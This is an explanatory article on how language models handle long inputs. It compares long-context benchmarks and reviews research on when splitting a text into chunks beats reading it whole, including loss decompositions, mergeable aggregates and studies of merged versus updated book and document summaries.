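Harder tests require the model to use more of the text. RULER includes tasks that require finding the most frequent words in the input. Zahn and Chana also asked questions that required several linked facts. Claude had no trouble with single facts, but the score on the linked-fact questions was only 31.6%, even with all the facts in the prompt.

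*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) separates load from length by keeping the input at about 128,000 tokens and changing the task. The input is a list of about 26,000 "words", each a random string of letters. In the basic version, the model has to find five neighbouring words that are in alphabetical order. It is easy to check any five words, but the right five could be anywhere in the list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the models' reasoning set to high.

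| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five neighbouring words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run of words in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find five in order, with eight near-misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with the near-misses next to the right answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

Every model did far worse at finding the longest run, which requires remembering the best run so far and checking to the end of the list. Eight near-misses, each a run of five words with one pair in the wrong order, brought all three models' scores almost to zero when scattered through the list. When Jain and Velingker moved the near-misses next to the right answer, the scores returned to at least their old level. Both versions had the same number of tokens and near-misses, so neither count can explain the difference. The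 models did worse because they had to make the same careful comparison in many distant places.

In another version, Jain and Velingker used shorter words, which put 60,000 words into the same number of tokens. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. (The 92% is higher than the figure in the table because they let the model write up to 128,000 tokens here, instead of 16,000.)

Models failed most often because they ran out of room to write, so the scores partly reflect how much space they had for reasoning. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 completed the basic task 25% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 2%. More space helped, but GPT-5.4's scores on the harder versions stayed below its score on the basic one. When a model gave a wrong sequence, even the first word was wrong, so the model had failed to find the right place, not merely copied badly.

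The tests are useful because real aggregation tasks have the same structure, even though a short program could find sorted words without a language model. To find every customer complaint that mentions a certain fault, a model must make the same judgement thousands of times, and many complaints will nearly match. Software could also easily split the sorted-word task by cutting the list into short overlapping pieces and having the model search each one separately.

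A graph search is much harder to split into chunks. In GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, the input is a long list of links between nodes. Suppose the list contains A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D, scattered among thousands of others. In one type of question, the model must find the parents of D, which are the nodes that link directly to it (B and C). In the other, it must do a breadth-first search, starting at a node and following links outward for a set number of steps. Two steps from A lead to D, but which links matter in the second step depends on the nodes reached in the first. If the links are in different chunks, no single chunk contains a full route from A to D.

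Anthropic published GraphWalks scores for its June 2026 models in the system card, which reports a model's test results. Agentpedia gives the figures for Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and for the older Opus 4.8. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that are listed.

| Test | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
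|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |

jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* lists the same scores for a million tokens and adds that the Mythos 5 results are averages over five attempts at the highest reasoning effort. On questions about parents, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. It could therefore pick out scattered links almost perfectly in an input of that size, and lost accuracy when it had to follow them step by step.

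The drop between 256,000 and a million tokens could come from the length of the input or from the size of the network to search, because the input consists almost entirely of links and the two grow together. Arjmandi's results help to separate them. In GraphWalks inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, he deleted links that could not affect the answer until a quarter of the text was left. None of the four models' scores changed significantly. GPT-5.5 went from 0.660 to 0.700 and Opus 4.7 from 0.701 to 0.660. At least for inputs of that size, the search itself seems to limit the models more than the amount of text around it.

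Comparable figures for the newest models are hard to find because developers now give more prominence to other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists one benchmark under "Long context", ProgramBench, which Anthropic also runs with teams of agents. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on coding, science, security and office work, but has no long-context category. Zhang and colleagues checked the main result tables for four Chinese models released in 2026. All four tables included tests of coding and of agents, but none included any of the seven families of long-context tests they looked for.

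Tests of agents involve long inputs and are closer to what customers pay for, but a good score doesn't show whether the model read everything in its window or used search to find the few passages it needed. The score of 79.4 for breadth-first search at a million tokens is from a model two releases older than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has probably improved on it, but its published comparison table doesn't show by how much.

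## When should splitting a text beat reading it whole?

Splitting a text keeps each input short, which limits position and length effects, but it can lose information in other ways. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to weigh these losses against each other. In the paper's system, each worker model processes one chunk, and a manager model merges the workers' outputs in one step.

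### Three kinds of loss

Xu and colleagues score answers between 0 and 1. Their framework compares four scores:

- $S_0$ is the score of the correct answer.
- $S_1$ is the score when every worker returns the most useful output that the required format allows, and the best possible manager combines these outputs.
- $S_2$ is the score when the actual manager combines the same perfect outputs.
- $S_3$ is the score when the actual manager combines what the actual workers return. This is the score the user gets.

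The system keeps a share $S_3/S_0$ of the ideal score. Multiplying and dividing by $S_1$ and $S_2$ breaks this share into three ratios:

$$\frac{S_3}{S_0}=\frac{S_1}{S_0}\times\frac{S_2}{S_1}\times\frac{S_3}{S_2}$$

The ratios on the right are the task fidelity, the aggregator fidelity and the model fidelity. (Fidelity here means the share of the score that survives, not the faithfulness of a summary.) The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if each loss is $L=-\ln(\text{fidelity})$, the losses add up:

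$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+L_{\text{aggregator}}+L_{\text{model}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the correct answer scores 1, the task fidelity is 0.90, the aggregator fidelity is 0.95 and the model fidelity is 0.92. The system scores 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.79. The losses are 0.105, 0.051 and 0.083, which add up to about 0.24, and $e^{-0.24}$ is again 0.79. Splitting therefore beats a single pass that scores 0.75 and loses to one that scores 0.85. A perfect manager would raise the score only to 0.83, still below 0.85. With perfect workers as well, the score could not exceed 0.90.

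The equation is true by construction, so it can't predict which method will score higher. To measure the three losses separately, researchers would need perfect worker outputs, which nobody has for a real book. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the losses directly and inferred them from how scores changed with chunk size.

### Which results can be merged?

Task loss is easiest to see with simple statistics, because one can prove whether the partial results contain enough information.

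A total can be computed exactly from the parts of a split text, because each worker adds up the numbers in its own part and the manager adds up the subtotals. Counting the customer complaints that mention a fault works the same way, as long as no complaint is cut in two.

Finding the second smallest number is harder. Suppose one worker has the numbers 2, 3 and 9, and another has 5, 6 and 7. If each returns its second smallest number, the manager receives 3 and 6, and the correct answer for the whole list is 3. Now change the 5 to a 1. The manager still receives 3 and 6, but the correct answer is now 2, so no manager can get both cases right. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the manager can always find the answer, because a number with two smaller ones in its own chunk can't be the second smallest overall.

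Together AI's *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a blog post from the company where several of the researchers work, uses the same task as an example of aggregator loss. But if the instruction to return one number is part of the required format, the failure is a task loss under the definitions above, because even the best manager would fail. Changing the workers' instructions solves the problem completely.

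For a median, returning a few more numbers isn't enough. Suppose three workers receive the chunks 1, 2, 3; 4, 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9. The chunk medians are 2, 5 and 8, and the overall median is 5. If 10, 11 and 12 replace 3, 6 and 9, the chunk medians stay the same but the overall median rises to 7. The overall median can lie anywhere within a chunk, so a worker has no way to pick which of its numbers to keep.

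Database researchers sort these cases into three classes, which Lenz and Thalheim (2009), in *A Formal Framework of Aggregation*, credit to Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues (1997), in *Data Cube*. A function is distributive if the partial results can be combined directly, as with totals, counts and minimums. It is algebraic if a fixed number of such results per chunk is enough to compute it. It is holistic if no fixed amount of storage per chunk is always enough. *Measures*, a set of University of Washington course notes, lists averages and the *N* smallest values as algebraic, and the median and the most frequent value as holistic.

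A small change in what workers return can remove the loss from splitting a text. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that an overall average can't be calculated from chunk averages alone. A chunk containing 0 and 2 has the same average as a chunk containing only 1. Add a second chunk containing only 0, and the overall average is 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. If each worker returns a sum and a count instead of an average, the manager can calculate the overall average correctly.

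Counting different customers rather than complaints adds another difficulty because someone who complains in two chunks must count only once. Song and colleagues used an established technique called HyperLogLog, which turns each identity into a pseudo-random number and records extreme values in a small table. A repeated identity leaves the table unchanged, and software merges two tables by keeping the larger value in each cell. With a 2-kilobyte table, the estimates for a million records were off by 1.6% on average. Cutting the records into as many as 256 segments gave exactly the same estimate as one pass.

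They then gave such estimates to two language models and asked questions that depended on the counts. On 94 questions whose records fit the context limit, Gemma 4 answered 100% correctly with the estimates, compared with 79.8% at best when it read the records itself. For Qwen 3.6, the figures were 96.8% and 57.4%. The software took the identities from labels in the dataset, so this part of the test involved almost no reading errors. A model that had to pick out names from free text would make more of these errors and score lower.

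*Mergeable summaries* (Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, 2013) calls data summaries mergeable if two can be combined into one that keeps the same guarantees on size and error. Prose summaries have only the size guarantee. A developer can limit the length of every merged summary of the mystery novel, but can't put a limit on how much of the plot is lost when a summary omits the brass key.

The limits above apply to a single round of work. If the manager can ask further questions, it can find the median by proposing a value, asking each worker how many numbers lie below it, and adjusting the value until half of them do. Each round is exact because the manager can add the workers' counts. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved more generally that a model that can call itself can solve any computable problem with an exponentially smaller working context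 than one that writes out all its reasoning in one sequence. But they stress that this doesn't shorten the text that a call must read. Their theorem therefore concerns long chains of reasoning and doesn't show that every question about a book can be answered from separate chapters.

### Does splitting win on every sufficiently long text?

Xu and colleagues argue that beyond some text length, a system of weaker models reading chunks will beat a stronger model reading everything. Their proposition assumes that the stronger model's loss grows superlinearly, meaning that the loss divided by the length $T$ increases without limit. It also assumes that the chunked system loses at most a fixed amount per chunk, including the loss from combining the results.

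With chunks of a fixed size, the number of chunks is proportional to $T$, so the loss from splitting is at most $cT$ for some constant $c$. A superlinear loss from reading the text whole eventually exceeds $cT$, however large $c$ is. The length at which this happens is the crossover length.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it says only which method is better, and both may be bad. A loss that grows in a straight line on the logarithmic scale is an exponential fall in the score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a text has $n$ chunks, that splitting loses $0.02n$ and that a single pass loses $0.0004n^2$:

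| Length in chunks | Score of a single pass | Score after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Splitting wins on every text longer than 50 chunks, and on none of them does it score above 0.37.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, observed something similar when they had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, track an account balance through a list of transactions. One version worked in a single growing conversation. The other started a new call after every five transactions, with only a short note from the previous call, much as in incremental updating. They ran both versions on 100 lists of each length and checked the final balance.

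| Transactions | Correct in one conversation | Correct with fresh starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

Fresh starts did better at every length, but with 100 transactions they still gave the wrong balance nine times out of ten. Errors build up less when the answer is in a single passage, as the date of a letter might be, because the other workers only have to report that they found nothing. The straight line is therefore an upper limit on the loss from splitting, and some tasks lose far less.

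The premise that loss grows superlinearly with text length in single-pass reading is more doubtful. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so its expected score need not fall below 0.25, nor its loss rise above $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A loss with a ceiling can't grow superlinearly forever. The system that splits the text can also guess, so the two methods might tie on extremely long texts.

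Measurements by Xu and colleagues give the premise mixed support. One task was to find the value paired with a given key in a list of random pairs. GPT-4o scored 1.00 at every length from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, so there was no loss for splitting to prevent. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.91 at 64,000 tokens to 0.15 at 128,000, which looks like a collapse, although 128,000 tokens was also the limit of its window. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had already fallen to 0.01 at 64,000 tokens and remained at 0.01 at 128,000.

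In another task, models had to find, for example, the second smallest number in a long list. When the list grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.54 to 0.33, and its total loss rose from 0.62 to 1.11. The model already had a loss of 0.40 on lists of 1,000 tokens, so the loss added by length more than tripled, from 0.22 to 0.71, while the total less than doubled. Over this range, the added loss grew faster than the list, but this result doesn't establish that the same happens at every length.

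Anchan and Sen offer a more useful condition, which depends on how the error rate at each step changes as the context grows:

- If the error rate stays flat, splitting never wins, because passing on a summary has a cost and brings no benefit.
- If it rises and then levels off, splitting wins on long tasks only when the loss that a fresh start avoids is greater than the loss from the handoff.
- If the loss per step rises without limit, splitting eventually wins.

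In their model, the total loss can also grow superlinearly, because every step in the ledger task has to succeed and each involves a longer context than the last. Even if the loss per step rises linearly, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This describes a long calculation better than a single question about a novel.

### The crossover length moves

In the invented example, the crossover comes at 0.02/0.0004 = 50 chunks. If a new model cuts the loss from length to a tenth of its previous value and nothing else changes, the crossover moves to 500 chunks, where splitting scores less than 0.0001. Better long-context reading therefore raises the crossover and makes it less useful. A new model may also read individual chunks more accurately, which lowers the crossover, so whether it rises or falls depends on which skill improves faster.

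Anchan and Sen predict that a single agent will win over a wider range of lengths with each generation of models that handle long contexts better. In an example with assumed values, the crossover beyond which splitting wins is 22 transactions. Halving the sensitivity to length moves it to 42. For gpt-oss-20b, they estimated a crossover at 10 transactions, or about 4,000 tokens, from separate measurements of the effect of length and the loss from a handoff. The shortest ledgers they tested had 20 transactions, so they confirmed that splitting wins beyond the estimated crossover but did not observe the crossover itself.

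The length at which splitting becomes better also depends on what counts as a mistake. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems. The model's arithmetic was wrong 5.5% of the time on the shortest inputs and 6% on the longest, but the share of replies without the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. There is no reason to split such an input if only the number matters, but someone who needs the exact format could first try repeating the instruction at the end.

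Short inputs are still useful, even though models have become better at reading long texts in a single pass. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found that on almost all the long-input tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol did at least as well when a harness let them open selected parts of the input as when they read all of it.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

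Xu and colleagues tested their framework with models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the crossover lengths of current models. They cut inputs of 128,000 tokens into equal chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The tasks were finding values and numbers, summarising a book, answering open and multiple-choice questions, and character inference, in which the model identifies a character whose name is hidden in a script.

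The table compares a single pass with the best result from any chunk size. The summary scores measure overlap in wording with a reference summary, and the open-question scores measure overlap with the correct answer in a similar way. The other scores are the share of answers that were correct.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, single pass | GPT-4o mini, best split | Llama 3.1 70B, single pass | Llama 3.1 70B, best split |
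|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Finding a number by rank | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summary | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Character inference | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped most where the partial results were easy to merge. Llama's best score with chunks for finding a number by rank was well above the 0.33 that GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached in a single pass.

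The gains on the other tasks are less certain, because the table shows scores for the best of seven chunk sizes, chosen after the results were known. On the open questions, Llama beat its single-pass score with chunks of 16,000 tokens, matched it at 8,000 and did worse at the other five sizes. On the multiple-choice questions, its single-pass score of 0.23 was no better than guessing. Splitting raised that to 0.46 with chunks of 4,000 tokens but lowered it to 0.15 with chunks of 1,000.

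Character inference was the exception. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens to 0.17 with chunks of 64,000, as one would expect if the clues to a character's identity are spread across many scenes. Xu and colleagues conclude that task loss dominates here, which is plausible. But the single pass also failed more than four times out of five, so the test shows only that splitting didn't help these models, not that reading the whole script solves the problem.

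*Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling (2026)* defines the evidence span as the shortest continuous stretch of text that contains everything needed for an answer. A chunk shorter than that can't contain all the evidence. In the mystery novel, the span runs from the gardener's key in chunk 3 to the unlocked study in chunk 41, which is most of the book. Overlapping neighbouring chunks doesn't help with a span that long. When Xu and colleagues added an overlap of 1,000 tokens, Llama's scores for character inference did not change, and its score on the open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 with chunks of 16,000 tokens.

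*ChunkRank (2026)* shows the same contrast on short documents, where length is unlikely to be a problem. Splitting and a single call effectively tied on two sets of questions that needed one fact, with splitting scoring 36 and 59 and the single call 35 and 57. On questions that required combining facts, the single call scored 55.1 and splitting scored 34.6. The test deliberately cut documents of about 1,300 tokens into 256-token chunks, and the system took the first answer that any chunk produced. Some of the gap is therefore aggregator loss, because the system had no way to combine two facts.

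### Choosing the instructions and the chunk size

Xu and colleagues also used a model as a planner, which rewrote the user's request as separate instructions for the workers and the manager. When the task was to find the second smallest number, the planner correctly instructed each worker to return two numbers. It could then revise its instructions once, based on mistakes on a few practice examples. On the number task and the multiple-choice questions, its instructions gave better results than passing the original request to every worker. The paper shows this gain as a gap between curves on a chart, without figures for its size.

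A planner can also cause evidence to be lost. In a sample multiple-choice question about what people plan to wear to a graduation, the planner assigned each worker to look for details about one of the four options. A worker following that instruction could ignore evidence for the other three in its chunk, and no other worker would see that chunk.

To choose a chunk size, Xu and colleagues tried each candidate on a few randomly chosen texts and kept the one with the best average score. They tested this method on open questions and summaries with three models, for six combinations in total. Using three texts per size led to the best available score in only one combination, compared with four for five texts and five for ten texts. The remaining misses were small, at most 0.04 with five texts. Testing seven chunk sizes on five texts each takes 35 runs.

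Such a trial can include a single pass as an eighth option for only five more calls.

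## Which approach gives the more complete and coherent summary?

The choice of score can decide which method wins. When people judge the summaries, merging tends to do well on clarity but worse on coverage of important content. Few studies measure both, and even fewer also test single-pass summarization.

### Merging and updating on 100 new books

Chang and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of hierarchical merging with incremental updating. They bought 100 books that had come out within the past year and had no summaries online. They avoided the standard collection of famous novels and study-guide summaries because GPT-4 had been trained on it and could complete several of the summaries from their opening words. GPT-4 summarised each of the 100 books once by merging and once by updating.

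Four experienced proofreaders spent about half an hour on each summary. They marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. When one proofreader checked passages that another had marked, they agreed about 80% of the time that the passage was confusing. Chang and colleagues sorted the errors into eight types. The table shows the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Merging | Updating |
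|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or object appears without explanation | 3.71 | 7.30 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 2.27 | 4.25 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 1.21 | 2.75 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or changes perspective | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the plot | 1.03 | 1.42 |
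| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is faulty | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The rates add up to about 13 for merging and 22 for updating. That ratio is smaller than the ratio of 353 to 840, so the updated summaries must also have had more sentences. Chang and colleagues think updating is less coherent because its instructions are harder to follow. At every step, the model has to decide what to take from the new chunk, what to drop from the running summary and whether to reorganise it, whereas merging only requires it to summarise or combine.

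The same four annotators then compared 100 pairs of summaries. They found the updated summary more detailed in 83% of pairs and the merged one in 11%. They more often judged the merged summary better structured (59% to 35%) and more logically consistent (53% to 38%). Overall, they preferred the merged summary in 54% of pairs and the updated one in 44%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 pairs. Some annotators chose a more detailed summary even though it was less coherent.

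The result on detail is weak evidence about coverage. The annotators' pay of $15 per pair did not cover reading the books, so they could tell whether a summary seemed detailed but not whether it had the right details. People can also prefer summaries with lower coverage ratings. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), organizing the material hierarchically lowered the coverage ratings of summaries by the small model Mistral-7B, but medical experts still preferred the hierarchical versions. For GPT-4 and Claude 3, the hierarchical versions often won more comparisons, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

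*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring coverage. GPT-4o-mini mapped the relationships between characters, events and ideas in each of 30 old novels and turned the important relationships into questions. Separate model calls produced summaries of each novel for 14 genres, such as romance or horror, each at most 300 tokens long. A model then answered the questions from the summaries. With GPT-4o-mini, answers from merged summaries scored 22.5 for overlap with the correct answers, and answers from updated summaries scored 21.9.

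When both methods had the same small amount of space, updating showed no advantage in content. But the difference is tiny, Miyazato and colleagues did not check their scores against human judgement, and a model may already know the plots of old novels. They also tested retrieval, but not a single pass. Retrieval scored lower than merging on books under 20,000 words (22.1 against 25.7) and matched it on books over 200,000 words.

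### What the coherence score leaves out

Human annotation was expensive, so Chang and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-4 to do the same job. It receives the whole summary, one sentence to judge and 42 labelled examples, and either reports no confusion or names an error and asks a question about it. The resulting score, BooookScore, is a simple proportion:

$$\text{BooookScore}=\frac{\text{sentences with no confusion}}{\text{all sentences in the summary}}$$

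GPT-4's summaries had an automatic score of 90.8% for merging and 82.4% for updating. The same calculation using the proofreaders' marks gave 89.4% and 82.1%, so the automatic score is a good substitute for these proofreaders.

Like them, it also does not detect omissions. If two of a summary's 20 sentences are confusing, one about the murderer's motive and one about a dog, the score is 90%, and deleting both raises it to 100%. The two errors count equally, although only the motive is essential. A clear sentence about something that never happened also counts as error-free, because GPT-4 is not given the book. Chang and colleagues checked whether the errors GPT-4 reported were real, but not how many it missed.

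They then used the score to test more models and chunk sizes.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| ChatGPT | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

With chunks of 88,000 tokens, updating caught up with merging, which gained nothing from the larger chunks. The average book had 190,000 tokens, which makes 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000, so the model had to revise its summary twice instead of 92 times.

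The summaries with large chunks had a different weakness, which the score could not measure. Claude 2's summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, left out the entire story of the first generation. Chang and colleagues say these summaries tended to omit key information from the beginning or middle and concentrate on the end, but this book is their only example, so it is hard to say how common the problem was.

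### A hundred documents, four methods

Claude 2's context window could hold almost half of an average book, but Chang and colleagues did not test single-pass summarization of a whole book. In February 2025, Pratapa and Mitamura compared single-pass reading, merging, updating and retrieval on collections of around 100 documents. They used WCEP and Background, which are current-events and background collections from Wikipedia and the news, and Summary of a Haystack.

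Laban and colleagues built Summary of a Haystack in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models wrote insights, such as one study's finding that remote workers are 35% less likely to be distracted, and then wrote news articles or conversations around them. A summary has to gather the insights that answer a query, and many of the 100 documents contain none of those insights.

Pratapa and Mitamura gave every method at most 128,000 tokens of each collection, shortening the longest documents first when a collection exceeded that limit. The limit made the comparison fair, but it removed one of the main advantages of splitting, its ability to handle texts of any length. It most affected Background, whose collections average about 192,000 words.

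The table shows average F1 scores across four open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Command-R and Jamba 1.5 Mini. The scores measure content shared with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Collection | Single pass | Merging | Updating | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a Haystack | 32.1 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 34.2 |
| Background | 13.6 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| WCEP | 30.0 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 29.5 |

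Merging and updating both scored below the single pass with every model on every collection. In a preliminary test on Summary of a Haystack with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, the single pass scored 29.2 and merging scored 9.2.

Pratapa, the first author, also compared the smaller Llama model's summaries with the reference summaries for 62 of the 92 examples in Summary of a Haystack. For each example, he picked the best and worst of the four summaries. He could pick more than one as best or worst, so the columns add up to more than 62.

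| Method | Times best | Times worst |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 45 | 4 |
| Single pass | 28 | 10 |
| Updating | 18 | 21 |
| Merging | 13 | 44 |

The only rater was also an author, which is a weakness, although he did not know which method had produced which summary. His ratings agree with the automatic scores for this collection. They are not evidence about the other two collections, where updating had the lowest average instead of merging.

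Retrieval did best on Summary of a Haystack because the query helps the software find the right documents. In an April 2025 follow-up, *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, Pratapa and Mitamura chose the amount of retrieved text separately for each model. Retrieval then beat the single pass for open models of every size they tried, up to 72 billion parameters. The gain was one or two points for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 trained for million-token inputs.

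### How the content got lost

The most informative result in the February paper is that the models found important content while reading a small piece and then lost it when they combined the pieces. For each example, Pratapa and Mitamura looked for the intermediate summary with the highest recall, meaning the largest share of the reference's content. On all three collections, these summaries contained more of the important content than the final merged or updated summary did, and also more than the single-pass summary did.

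Merging made the summaries more abstract at each level. In one example, according to the reference, China would raise its tariffs on $60 billion of American goods from 10% to 25%. An intermediate summary included the Chinese tariffs and the $60 billion, but described the rise from 10% to 25% as an American increase on Chinese goods. The final summary described an escalating trade war between the two countries and gave no figures. Summaries built by updating more often lost content because they moved on to another subject. One running summary correctly included the United States' decision to lift its steel and aluminium tariffs on Canada and Mexico, but after further documents the final version was about asylum seekers in Canada.

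This result shows that the information was still available before the last steps and that better merging could in principle keep it. But a user couldn't necessarily beat the single pass by stopping early, because Pratapa and Mitamura used the reference to pick the best intermediate summary, and a user has no reference. In WCEP, the reference is about 34 words on one event, so a summary of a single article about that event may match it almost perfectly, but it is hard to know which of the 76 articles that is.

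Most of the loss doesn't depend on the number of merging levels, although repeated merging did cause errors in the tree that Wu and colleagues built in 2021. Pratapa and Mitamura also tried merging with an input limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 4,096, which should let all 100 document summaries fit into a single merge. The smaller Llama model then scored 17.5, compared with 16.0 under the lower limit and 33.9 in a single pass.

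Irrelevant documents explain part of the gap between merging and a single pass. When Pratapa and Mitamura kept only the documents that contained the wanted insights, the average score rose from 15.0 to 26.4 for merging and from 32.1 to 36.7 for the single pass. When merging, the model summarizes every document, and the summaries of irrelevant ones leave less room for the rest.

The instructions probably also contributed. Pratapa and Mitamura used the same short prompt at every step, telling the model to answer a question about a document and be concise. They did not tell it when the "document" was a set of partial summaries, or ask it to keep names and numbers. In one case, an intermediate summary gave a full account of what some colleagues had said about remote work and productivity, but the final output was one sentence confirming that the conversation discussed productivity. They acknowledge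 that better prompts might have improved some results, so the test may underrate merging as a developer would set it up today.

### One story and many reports

These results don't contradict those of Chang and colleagues, whose only comparison was between merging and updating, mainly on coherence. The methods also have to do different things to summarize a novel than to summarize a collection of news reports.

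Most chunks of a novel contain new events, but consecutive chapters are parts of one story, so when the model merges their summaries, the same characters will usually appear in both. In Pratapa and Mitamura's system, one merge could combine around 20 summaries, and neighbouring documents might have little to do with each other.

News reports overlap, and the overlap can show what is important. Suppose ten articles about a flood each open with a different family's escape and mention in the fifth paragraph that a dam had failed. If the model summarises each article in 35 words, it will probably keep the escape and drop the dam failure. The merge step then receives ten summaries that leave out the only fact all ten articles share. A model that reads the articles together can see that fact ten times. The brass key in the mystery novel is lost for a different reason, because it is mentioned only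 once.

The order of the text matters more for updating than for merging. In a novel, the next chapter usually continues the story, so the running summary remains relevant. In WCEP and Summary of a Haystack, the order of the documents means little, and the model may have to revise a good summary dozens of times after reading irrelevant material. Updating still beat merging on Summary of a Haystack, perhaps because the model could leave the summary unchanged when a document did not answer the query, whereas merging required a new summary for every document.

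### Evidence from newer models

Direct comparisons using newer models are rare. The closest is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), which used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to summarise 50 European Parliament debates of about 25 speeches each. The models summarised the debates in a single pass and with two kinds of merging. In one-level merging, the model summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and arguments, then combined these notes into a summary of the debate. Two-level merging added a step in between, in which the model wrote separate overviews of all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals.

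To measure coverage, another model tried to reconstruct each speech from the finished summary, and software compared the result with the original. A speaker who is missing from the summary scores close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues then fitted a curve to the scores by speaking order. The curve implies these scores for a speech at the start, middle and end of a debate:

| Model and method | First speech | Middle speech | Last speech |
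|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single pass | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, one-level merging | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5, two-level merging | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single pass | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one-level merging | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two-level merging | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Merging gave speakers in the middle more space and the first speakers less. Telling the model to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the bias. Length can hardly explain the single pass's poor coverage, because 25 speeches take up only a small part of these models' context windows.

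Merging does better here than in Pratapa and Mitamura's tests, probably because the summaries have different purposes. A fair account of a debate needs something from every speaker, and merging starts with notes on every speech, whereas a good summary of 100 news reports leaves most of them out. The headings may also have helped, but the single pass had none, so the test can't separate their effect from that of merging. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ravaut and colleagues (2024), who found that merging improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a fixed structure, but made summaries worse in every other domain they tried. Cunningham and colleagues did not measure how well the summaries read.

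No published study seems to compare merging with a single pass on whole novels using the models of 2026. Two studies from that year do show how complete single-pass summaries are. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 novels averaging 147,000 tokens. They used another model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and did the same with the novels' Wikipedia plot summaries.

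The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22% of chapters. The nine models skipped 27% on average with the full text in the prompt and 42% with only the title and author. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, but these figures combine prompts with and without the text, so both probably skipped fewer when given the text. GPT 5.4 also wrote longer summaries than Wikipedia's editors, which makes it easier to mention every chapter. By this rough measure, the best single-pass summaries are about as complete as those written by people.

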